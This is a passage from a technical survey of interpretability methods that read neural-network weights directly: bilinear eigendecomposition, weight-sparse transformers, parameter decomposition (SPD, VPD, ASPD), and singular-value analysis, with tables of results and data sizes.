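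To analyse the layer, a researcher chooses an output direction, such as the score for the digit 3, and adds up the neurons' interaction matrices according to how much each neuron contributes to it. Averaging the sum with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue, λ. The output becomes a simple sum:

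output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For a neuron that multiplies two inputs, a and b, the sum of the eigenvector terms is ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². With a = 3 and b = 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3, which equals ab. The decomposition is exact, and each eigenvector contributes independently of the others.

Pearce and colleagues tested this on a bilinear network that recognises handwritten digits. Keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many of the leading eigenvectors look like the digit or a part of it when drawn as images, although the clearest ones came from models trained with added noise and a penalty on large weights. Models of the same size trained from different starting points had very similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which is good evidence that the method finds something stable.

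Eigenvectors can still be misleading. The three images that most strongly activate the top eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. Pearce and colleagues think another eigenvector, which has a negative eigenvalue and detects horizontal lines, cancels this mistake. Squaring also discards the sign, so one eigenvector can respond to two opposite patterns.

Depth is a bigger obstacle, because each eigenvector in one layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it. In a network 300 numbers wide, the output for one digit has 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before and 27 million in the one before that. Pearce and colleagues doubt that a full decomposition would help with very large models or models with attention. The change of architecture seems practical, though. Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than the gated layers in common use, and a language model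 with 1.1 billion parameters could be fine-tuned into a bilinear one with little data.

### Training models with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept the nonlinearity and tried to reduce superposition instead. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so it can't easily spread a concept across many of them.

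After every training step, the method sets all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Most of them have 8 layers and a width of 2,048.

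To measure how interpretable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average activation. The remaining connections, or edges, are the circuit. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable overall performance. Removing a circuit's parts while leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance on its task.

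One circuit, with just 9 edges, determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so the final token attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

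The circuit for matching nested brackets measures the depth of nesting by averaging over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These are unusually complete explanations, but Gao and colleagues found all of them by running the models on task examples. They also considered whether someone could trace the same circuits from the weights alone. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of its parts' 41 edges, and they were optimistic about tracing it this way. The parts of the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 edges, and they thought tracing it might be difficult. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They thought progress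 on that circuit would be difficult without task data. One plausible success out of three is a modest result, since they had picked all three circuits for their apparent simplicity.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They improved both performance and interpretability by making a model larger without adding nonzero weights, but had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still lists both the computing demand and the size limit as open problems.

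A sparse model can also be trained alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between them. In one experiment, changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translating that change made the dense model much more likely to print the other mark. This might make it possible to interpret models people actually use, but it requires activations from both models.

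### Do individual weights mean anything?

Ideally, each nonzero weight in a sparse model would have a purpose that fits in a sentence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether this is so in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, ran the model and recorded where its predictions changed. They then used a language model to write up to 100 short Python functions based on those places, each a hypothesis about when the weight matters.

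The test scores a guess about a weight's function by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the guessed function applies. For the guess to pass, this must undo at least 75 percent of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it only where the function doesn't apply must undo no more than 25 percent. The function may cover at most half of the text, which rules out guesses such as "always". The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten unseen samples of text.

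| Model | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

One weight that passed matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from". The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31 percent, but the stricter figures are safer. Even those depend on which language model writes the guesses. Switching it changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points at the standard threshold, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

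The gap between sparse and dense models therefore looks real, but the exact rates are uncertain. Most of the surviving weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have roles that a short test on nearby tokens can't express, such as reacting to any mention of a person. Even a passing function shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method also needs data, since every guess requires running the model again.

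### Making existing weights sparse

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper alternative to retraining a frontier model at hundreds of times the cost, which nobody is likely to do. The method approximates an existing weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are mostly or partly zeros. Between A and B are bottleneck units, each of which reads some of the inputs, computes one number and writes it to some of the outputs. Researchers can remove these units one at a time and observe the effect.

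A limited number of nonzero entries can't reproduce W perfectly, so the standard version chooses them to minimise the error on a sample of real activations. It needs very few activations. For one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, 16,384 tokens were enough to produce a replacement that barely affected the model's predictions. A transcoder for the same matrix needed about 2 million tokens to do similarly well.

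The resulting circuits are smaller too. In a task where GPT-2 must complete a range of years with a later year, a sparser version of the decomposition needed 12,303 edges to keep the model's full performance, while the transcoder needed 184,320. These circuits are still far larger than the 9-edge one. When A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W, each of the 768 units has 1,536 edges on average, compared with 3,840 if no entries in A or B were zero.

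The zero-data version ignores the activations and makes AB as close to W as possible. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard version. Despite this larger error, the standard version harmed the model's predictions less, because it uses its entries for directions that occur in real text.

Yan and colleagues report that zero-data units still produce useful circuits. With milder sparsity, three units preserved 96 percent of GPT-2's score on a task involving Python documentation. The experiment replaces only one matrix in GPT-2, so the score may be high partly because that matrix contributes little to the task. To guard against this, Yan and colleagues also remove the chosen units and measure how much the score drops. Both tests, and the ranking that picks the units, run the model on task examples, so the method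 can build its units from weights alone but needs data to identify which ones matter.

The method also doesn't find a unique answer, because the units depend on the starting point, the number of nonzero entries and the error being minimised. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated, and the researchers had to fine-tune the nonzero entries on 16.4 million tokens to recover much of the lost performance. They tested only one matrix in their largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

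### What these analyses read and return

The sizes in this table assume 16 bits per number and refer to GPT-2 small unless the table names another model. The estimate for descriptions of weights allows 200 bytes per function.

| Analysis | What it reads | What it returns | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores between all pairs of tokens, one first-layer head | Weights | 2.5 billion scores | 5.1 GB |
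| The 1,000 strongest pairs from that table | Weights | Token pairs and scores | 6 kB |
| Composition scores for all pairs of heads | Weights | 28,512 scores | 57 kB |
| Ten eigenvectors per digit, bilinear digit classifier | Weights | 100 vectors | 60 kB |
| Quotation-mark circuit, weight-sparse model | Weights and activations | 9 edges | About 100 bytes |
| Descriptions of 50,000 single weights, weight-sparse model | Weights, activations and outputs | Short Python functions | 10 MB |
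| Sparse decomposition of one feed-forward matrix, half the entries | Weights, and activations in the standard version | Two sparse matrices | 2.7 MB |

The full table of token pairs for one head is about 20 times the size of GPT-2 small, so a job would have to pick out the strongest pairs on the server. Composition scores remain manageable at larger model sizes. A model with 5,120 heads, as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, has about 39 million scores, which take up 78 MB. Sending them all at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour would take eight days, but sending a list of the strongest few hundred would take seconds.

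The sparse decomposition's two matrices total 2.7 MB, 58 percent of the original matrix's size, and do nearly the same job. A protected system could build them and run experiments on them, but sending them out would amount to releasing a compressed copy of the weights.

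## Can weights be split into parts that each do one job?

Yan and colleagues' sparse decomposition gives different units from different starting points, so a close match to the original matrix doesn't show which units are right. Parameter decomposition adds an ablation test, in which researchers look for pieces of a matrix that are necessary on some inputs and can be removed on the rest.

Each piece, called a subcomponent, is a matrix of rank one. Like a piece of an SVD, it reads the input along one direction, the read vector v, and writes along another, the write vector u. Bushnaq and colleagues express each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, Δ:

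W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The directions in an SVD have to be perpendicular, which limits the number of pieces. Subcomponents can outnumber both the rows and the columns of the matrix, which is sometimes necessary when features are in superposition.

In a toy example, a layer receives two numbers that hold three features, in directions 120 degrees apart. Three neurons each read one of those directions and apply a ReLU. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and output 1, 0 and 0. The layer's weight matrix has three rows and two columns, so SVD splits it into two pieces, and at least two of the three features need both. Splitting the matrix by neuron gives three subcomponents, and each feature needs only one. When only A is present, the other two subcomponents produce negative numbers, which the ReLU turns into zeros, so shrinking or deleting them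 in any combination leaves the output unchanged.

### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition to have four properties:

- Faithful to the parameters: the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights.
- Minimal: each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
- Mechanistically faithful: ablating the unneeded subcomponents, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output unchanged.
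- Simple: each subcomponent contains as little computational machinery as possible.

The words "in any combination" make the third requirement strict. Suppose one subcomponent raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it a lot, so both count as necessary.

Without this condition, a decomposition could be a lookup table. Someone could invent one piece for each text in the dataset, fit it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and call every other piece unneeded. The pieces would reproduce every output but show nothing about how the model works. The condition rules this out because leaving a few of the supposedly unneeded pieces switched on would spoil the output.

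### How the training works

Nobody can test every combination of ablations on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train a second network, the causal-importance function, alongside the subcomponents. It reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it can lose any amount of it. The training program then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

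m = g + (1 − g) × r

The number r can be anything from 0 to 1, and the mask lies between g and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The program runs the model with the masked subcomponents and compares its predictions with the original model's. Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties.

| Penalty | What makes it large | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
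| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions when r is random | Mechanistically faithful |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when an optimiser picks r to do the most damage | Mechanistically faithful |
| Importance | Many subcomponents with g above 0 | Minimal |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | Simple |
| Remainder | Large entries in Δ | Faithful to the parameters |

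The importance penalty sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. Lowering p brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency penalty is included because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent matters on eight tokens, four for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the importance penalty at 8, because each half matters on four tokens. The frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's total by log₂(1 + total). This gives 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂5 = 18.6 for the pair, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and say that the field has no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

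### Why random ablations were not enough

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the model, so 10,000 components of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take up 1.4 million GB. Users also had to choose in advance how many components the model would use on each input, a number nobody knows for a real model. APD estimated each component's importance from gradients, which often predict the effect of ablation poorly.

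*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, introduced rank-one subcomponents, the trained importance function and random masks. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model used to study APD, and in two harder models where APD had worked poorly.

Random masks were too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each change a word's score by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Under random masks, these changes mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by about 0.3. An optimiser that keeps only the upward changes shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when a decomposition was trained with random masks alone, an optimiser could choose masks that made the predictions worse than random guesses.

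Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the subcomponents against such an optimiser. It also adds the frequency penalty and an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents that work together across matrices. The researchers seldom needed these groups.

An unrestricted optimiser would be too strict a test, because the 100 small changes could be harmless interference from superposition that no ordinary ablation would align so precisely. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same value of r for a subcomponent throughout a batch of texts, so it has to exploit faults that recur across texts. They have not settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

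### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1 percent.

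They then measured the model's prediction error, or loss, with different subcomponents running. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Randomly masked subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
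| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the subcomponents it supposedly needs, the model predicts no better than the original did after 12 percent of its training. This measure makes the damage look worse than the increase in loss does, because models improve slowly late in training. In earlier work, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave 10 percent on the same measure, although the two models may not be comparable.

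The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of optimisation, the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 (0 means identical predictions). The divergence rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most 10.8. The third requirement therefore holds only against a fairly weak optimiser, and Bushnaq and colleagues list this among their method's main limitations.

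### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders also describe a layer with parts that are mostly inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders, then with subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose. With the usual training for each method, subcomponents raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, the comparison gives subcomponents an advantage, because they train on the model's final predictions while transcoders usually train to imitate one layer at a time.

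The lead disappeared when the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, but subcomponents were still more stable. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that earlier transcoders have altered, and each set of transcoders did well only on the kind it had trained on.

| Method | Rise in loss, same inputs as in training | Rise in loss, other inputs |
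|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The second set of transcoders apparently learned to correct one another's errors as well as imitate the layers, so they are a good replacement for the model but a less reliable account of how it works.

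Transcoders also use more features when given a longer list, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 10,000 above).

### An attention behaviour spread over several heads

The query-key matrix of an attention head splits neatly into subcomponents. If v and u belong to a query subcomponent, and v′ and u′ to a key subcomponent, the pair adds this much to the attention score between the current token x and an earlier token y:

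(v·x) × (u·u′) × (v′·y)

The score is the sum over all pairs. The model also rotates queries and keys according to the distance between the tokens, so a pair can be strong at short distances and weak at long ones. Bushnaq and colleagues can calculate these strengths almost entirely from the weights. They use data only to determine whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

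The model's second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. One pair is especially strong for recent tokens, and the model needs both of its members on more than 96 percent of tokens. Their weights are largest in a head that puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, but extend into other heads. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

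Composition scores and projection kernels compare whole heads, so neither could have isolated this pair. But the query subcomponent does more than one job, depending on which key subcomponent it pairs with. It also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, and this second pair directs several heads to earlier boundaries in the text.

### The princess and her crown

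After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and trained new importance values for this one prediction. They first used these values directly as masks, which switched unneeded subcomponents off completely.

Six subcomponents were then enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

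This explanation failed the adversarial test. When an optimiser could switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the computations that lead to other words. Training the importance values against an optimiser kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks found then lowered the probability only to 0.443. The researchers don't claim to understand all 150. One of them, on the femaleness path, also responds to scientific text, so it probably does more than one job.

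They repeated the search with a prince who lost "his" crown. The robust circuit had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence. The small circuit again had six. When the model ran the princess sentence with those six, it predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the published work on finding circuits with masks probably has the same weakness. The 9-edge quotation-mark circuit may be an example, because Gao and colleagues froze every other part at its average activation when they searched for it.

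### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They had to make "o" likely only after colons that begin emoticons, because most colons have other uses.

The third feed-forward layer has six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to anything else. The researchers replaced one subcomponent's write vector, a list of 768 numbers, with the direction that raises the score of "o". The edited model tended to produce surprised faces.

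They also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained correction to a matrix, and penalised them for changing other predictions. They then compared the adapters with the hand edit by measuring how much each changed predictions on other text at a given probability of "o". Adapters trained on just 10 examples did better than the hand edit within 20 tokens of the emoticon, but worse across the rest of the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better in both regions.

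The researchers call the task cherry-picked and the result preliminary. The experiment shows that a subcomponent's two vectors can be enough to plan a working edit. Editing this way has no demonstrated practical advantage yet, except perhaps where examples are scarce or someone needs to understand the edit. Finding the subcomponent required a complete decomposition, which is far more work than training an adapter.

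### Decomposing only what a question needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce that work in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They look only for the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs, which can be as small as one prompt. A single high-rank component handles everything else.

Researchers extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, from a four-layer transformer. This took about 7 percent of the computing used for the model's published decomposition. In a 12-layer transformer, they deleted some memorised sequences and rewired others, with negligible effects on other inputs.

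Targeted decomposition is useful for studying a behaviour that researchers can already illustrate with examples. It is much less useful for discovering behaviours nobody has thought to look for, because it leaves the catch-all component unexplained.

### One matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model

VPD scores subcomponents mainly by the model's final predictions, but in a deep model the effects of one matrix pass through many layers before they reach those predictions. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. They train a sparse autoencoder at the same time and link each subcomponent to one of the autoencoder's features, so that the subcomponent is active only when the feature is. They call this method activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

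Their largest test used Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. They decomposed one matrix, the attention output matrix in layer 17, into 36,864 pieces, using 2 billion tokens of text. About 32 pieces were active per token. They also decomposed one matrix in each of two smaller models.

To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

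| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, these edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. The absolute score was still low, since the chosen feature changed only about 5 percent as much as the other features did.

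VPD did badly on the larger models, but the two methods have different aims. Cao and colleagues dropped the penalties that make the pieces add up to the weights and keep them removable in any combination, because the penalties had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Bushnaq and colleagues treat subcomponents as candidates for the model's own mechanisms mainly because of those penalties. ASPD's pieces are easier to interpret, and on Qwen they are better for editing than the transcoder's, but there is less reason to think they are the parts the model really uses.

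Cao and colleagues decomposed only one whole model, GPT-2 small, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. They used these pieces to study how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John. A piece for repeated names in one head and an induction piece in another both feed a later head that suppresses the repeated name. Removing one query-key pair from that later head substantially weakened its usual attention pattern. Some pieces were less specific than the researchers had hoped. For example, they were looking for "token after John" but found a piece that represents "token following a name".

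### Cost and scale

By a rough estimate from Bushnaq and colleagues' settings, VPD took more compute than training the original model. The decomposition used 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the original model, but its importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyzes. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, training this network alone took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, twice as many as training the original model. Repeatedly running the masked model and updating the adversarial masks adds to the total.

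The same design would be hard to use on a frontier model. For each token, the importance network reads the 27,648 activations entering all 24 matrices. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it would have to read about 6 million. If the importance network kept its width of 2,048, its first matrix alone would have about 12 billion weights. Bushnaq and colleagues expect scaling up to require better importance functions and adversarial optimisers. Applying VPD to a new model also usually takes extensive tuning of two learning rates and the weight of the importance penalty.

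It is unclear whether the parts are unique, and testing larger models would not settle the question. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching read vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 and the write vectors 0.48. Complete subcomponents, which combine both vectors, scored 0.28, compared with 0.01 for random subcomponents, so the agreement is weak but above chance. Transcoders trained one layer at a time reached 0.81. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a subcomponent can usefully describe what the weights do without being the only correct description.

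### What the method reads and returns

VPD needs the weights, the activations entering every matrix it decomposes, and the model's full predictions. It also needs gradients to optimize the subcomponents, the importance network and the adversarial masks. The sizes below assume 16 bits per number, 6 bytes per connection in a circuit and 50 bytes per label.

| Product | Size |
|---|---|
| The 24 original matrices, four-layer model | 57 MB |
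| Their 38,912 subcomponents | 242 MB |
| Importance network | 1.1 GB |
| Labels of about eight words for 10,000 subcomponents | 500 kB |
| Circuit of 150 subcomponents for "her", all possible connections | 67 kB |
| One subcomponent of a Llama query matrix | 33 kB |
| 16,384 subcomponents of that matrix | 537 MB |

The 16,384 subcomponents take up four times as much space as the query matrix, and a faithful set of them is also a copy of the weights. The labels are small, but producing them could mean sending out much more data. Bushnaq and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, through an outside service, to write the labels from up to 30 excerpts of 41 tokens per subcomponent. For 10,000 subcomponents, that is up to 12 million tokens, or about 50 MB of plain text, plus the importance and activation values attached to the excerpts. To keep this data inside a protected system, the model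 that writes the labels would have to run there too.

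## What do the singular values and vectors of weight matrices show?

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into singular values and vectors in a single calculation, without training or text. If the singular values all differ, the result is unique except for the signs of the vectors. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, needs a long training run and gives different subcomponents each time. Some researchers use the singular values alone to judge how far training has moved a matrix from its random starting point. Others try to work out what each singular vector means.

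### The spectrum of a random matrix

A model's weights start as random numbers, and the singular values of a large random matrix (its spectrum) follow a known pattern, the Marchenko-Pastur law. Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nearly all its singular values then lie between two limits:

ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m)

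Between the limits, the density of singular values at ν is:

density = √[(ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)] / (πσ²mν)

If σ is 0.01, a random matrix the size of the Llama model's query matrix has singular values between 0 and 1.81, and a random matrix the size of its feed-forward matrices has them between 0.79 and 2.60. A value well outside these limits is unlikely to arise by chance. Only the feed-forward matrices can have outliers below the lower limit, because the query matrix is square, which makes its lower limit 0, and singular values can't be negative.

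*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this random baseline with three trained models: BERT (an older Google model), Pythia (410 million parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion parameters). In all three, the query matrices had more large outliers than the attention output matrices, which stayed close to the baseline. In Pythia, a late layer had many more large singular values than an early one.

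An outlier singular value suggests that training changed a direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction. To test this, Staats and colleagues recorded the activations entering each matrix, found the perpendicular directions along which they vary independently, and compared these with the matrix's own input directions. In one BERT feed-forward matrix, the outlier directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one of the activation directions, whereas the best match for a random direction would be roughly 0.1. Directions with singular values inside the Marchenko-Pastur limits had much lower similarity. The weights alone were therefore enough to find the directions that matter for real text, but confirming this required activations.

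### Small singular values

Compression methods often keep a matrix's largest singular values and drop the rest. To test what this loses, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse Pythia predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

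In a non-square matrix, every singular value starts well above zero, so training can make the layer ignore a direction by lowering the corresponding singular value. In Pythia, the largest singular values already matched the activations after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but the smallest came to match them only late in training.

Small singular values seemed to matter even more after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterward lowered it sharply. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with small singular values, and warn that compressing a model after safety training might undo that training.

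The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because fine-tuning could repair the damage only when the removal came first. The small singular values may have mattered before fine-tuning too, as they did in Pythia, which nobody had fine-tuned. The warning about safety training is reasonable, but the experiment only involved answering questions. Either way, a job that returns just the largest singular values would leave out something important, and returning all of them takes little extra work.

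### Can the spectrum show how good a model is?

Martin and Mahoney use the spectrum to judge how well training has worked. They study the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which are the squares of the singular values. In many trained networks, the largest eigenvalues thin out slowly, roughly following a power law:

density at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

If α is 4, doubling λ divides the density by 16. If α is 2, it divides the density by only 4, so the distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that very large eigenvalues are more common. They interpret a heavy tail as a sign that the matrix has learned structure from its data.

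Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) proposed using weights to predict trends in model quality without training or test data. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* that Martin and Mahoney's measure correlates with the quality of training. Such a measure would suit a protected system well, because the job that computes it needs no text and can return one number per matrix.

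Some small experiments by Staats and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, though they did not measure α. They trained two image classifiers of the same shape. The one trained normally reached 53 percent accuracy, while the one whose training kept its weights close to their random starting values reached 44 percent.

But a matrix that looks random can still be essential. Another experiment froze the first two layers of a classifier at their random values and trained the rest, which gave 46 percent accuracy. Removing 80 percent of the singular values from those two layers reduced the classifier to random guessing, because the later layers had learned to rely on details of the random layers' output. A classifier with all its layers trained still reached 50 percent accuracy after the same removal.

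A spectrum can also change without affecting behaviour. If one head's query weights are multiplied by ten and its key weights are divided by ten, every attention score stays the same. If the Llama query matrix were the random one above, this rescaling would give it 128 outlying singular values between about 8 and 10. Conversely, two matrices with the same spectrum can behave differently. The introduction's matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), has singular values 3 and 1, and so does the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Given the input (3, 1), the introduction's matrix prints the second word, while the other gives scores of 9 and 1 and prints the first.

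A heavy tail may therefore help researchers compare similar models or find a layer that has barely trained. It is weak evidence for comparing models trained in different ways, and it can't show what any of them learned.

### Reading singular vectors as words

Millidge and Black proposed the standard method for interpreting singular vectors in 2022. They take the output-value matrix of an attention head, which determines what the head copies, and decompose it with SVD. Each output singular vector lies in the residual stream, so they can compare it with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and list the closest tokens.

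Suppose an output direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the vocabulary has three tokens, "doctor" at (0.8, 0.8), "nurse" at (1, 0.5) and "seven" at (−1, 0.2). Their dot products with the direction are 1.12, 1.10 and −0.68, so the direction seems to be about medical jobs. But its sign is arbitrary, because reversing both the input and output directions leaves the matrix unchanged. With the sign reversed, "seven" has the highest dot product. A researcher therefore has to check the tokens with the highest and lowest dot products, or have a rule for choosing the sign.

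Millidge and Black found that many of these lists made sense, and that in some heads most of the directions concerned a single topic. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and also looked at input directions. He examined three of the model's twelve layers, which he numbered from 0.

| Layer | Heads with an interpretable pattern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0 of 12 | None |
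| 5 (middle) | 1 of 12 | Politics and chemistry |
| 11 (last) | 9 of 12 | Gender words, places, names, jobs and industries |

In the last layer's head for jobs and industries, for example, one direction maps "Dairy" to "USDA", the US agriculture department, and another maps "trading" to "Sales".

Despite the failure in the first layer, most of its heads did something intelligible when Molina passed the vectors for common nouns through them. They returned the same noun, so "time" produced "time". The layers probably differ because the last one contributes almost directly to the model's output, where the vocabulary is the right reference. Earlier layers mainly produce input for other layers, which may respond to features that no word describes. Molina also judged the patterns himself, so the counts depend partly on how readily he sees a theme in a list of words.

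The direction with the largest singular value isn't necessarily the most informative. Brown, who co-wrote the 2022 study of image networks, said in an online discussion that the top direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In one network, it tended to respond to fur or hair, which appear in many kinds of image. Some of the other directions were easier to interpret than neurons.

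### Directions as mixtures of concepts

A list of nearest words can also be incomplete. If a direction stands for a red apple and the list of concepts contains only "red" and "apple", the closest match captures only one of the two. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts. The paper studies CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, so directions in its image network can be described with phrases.

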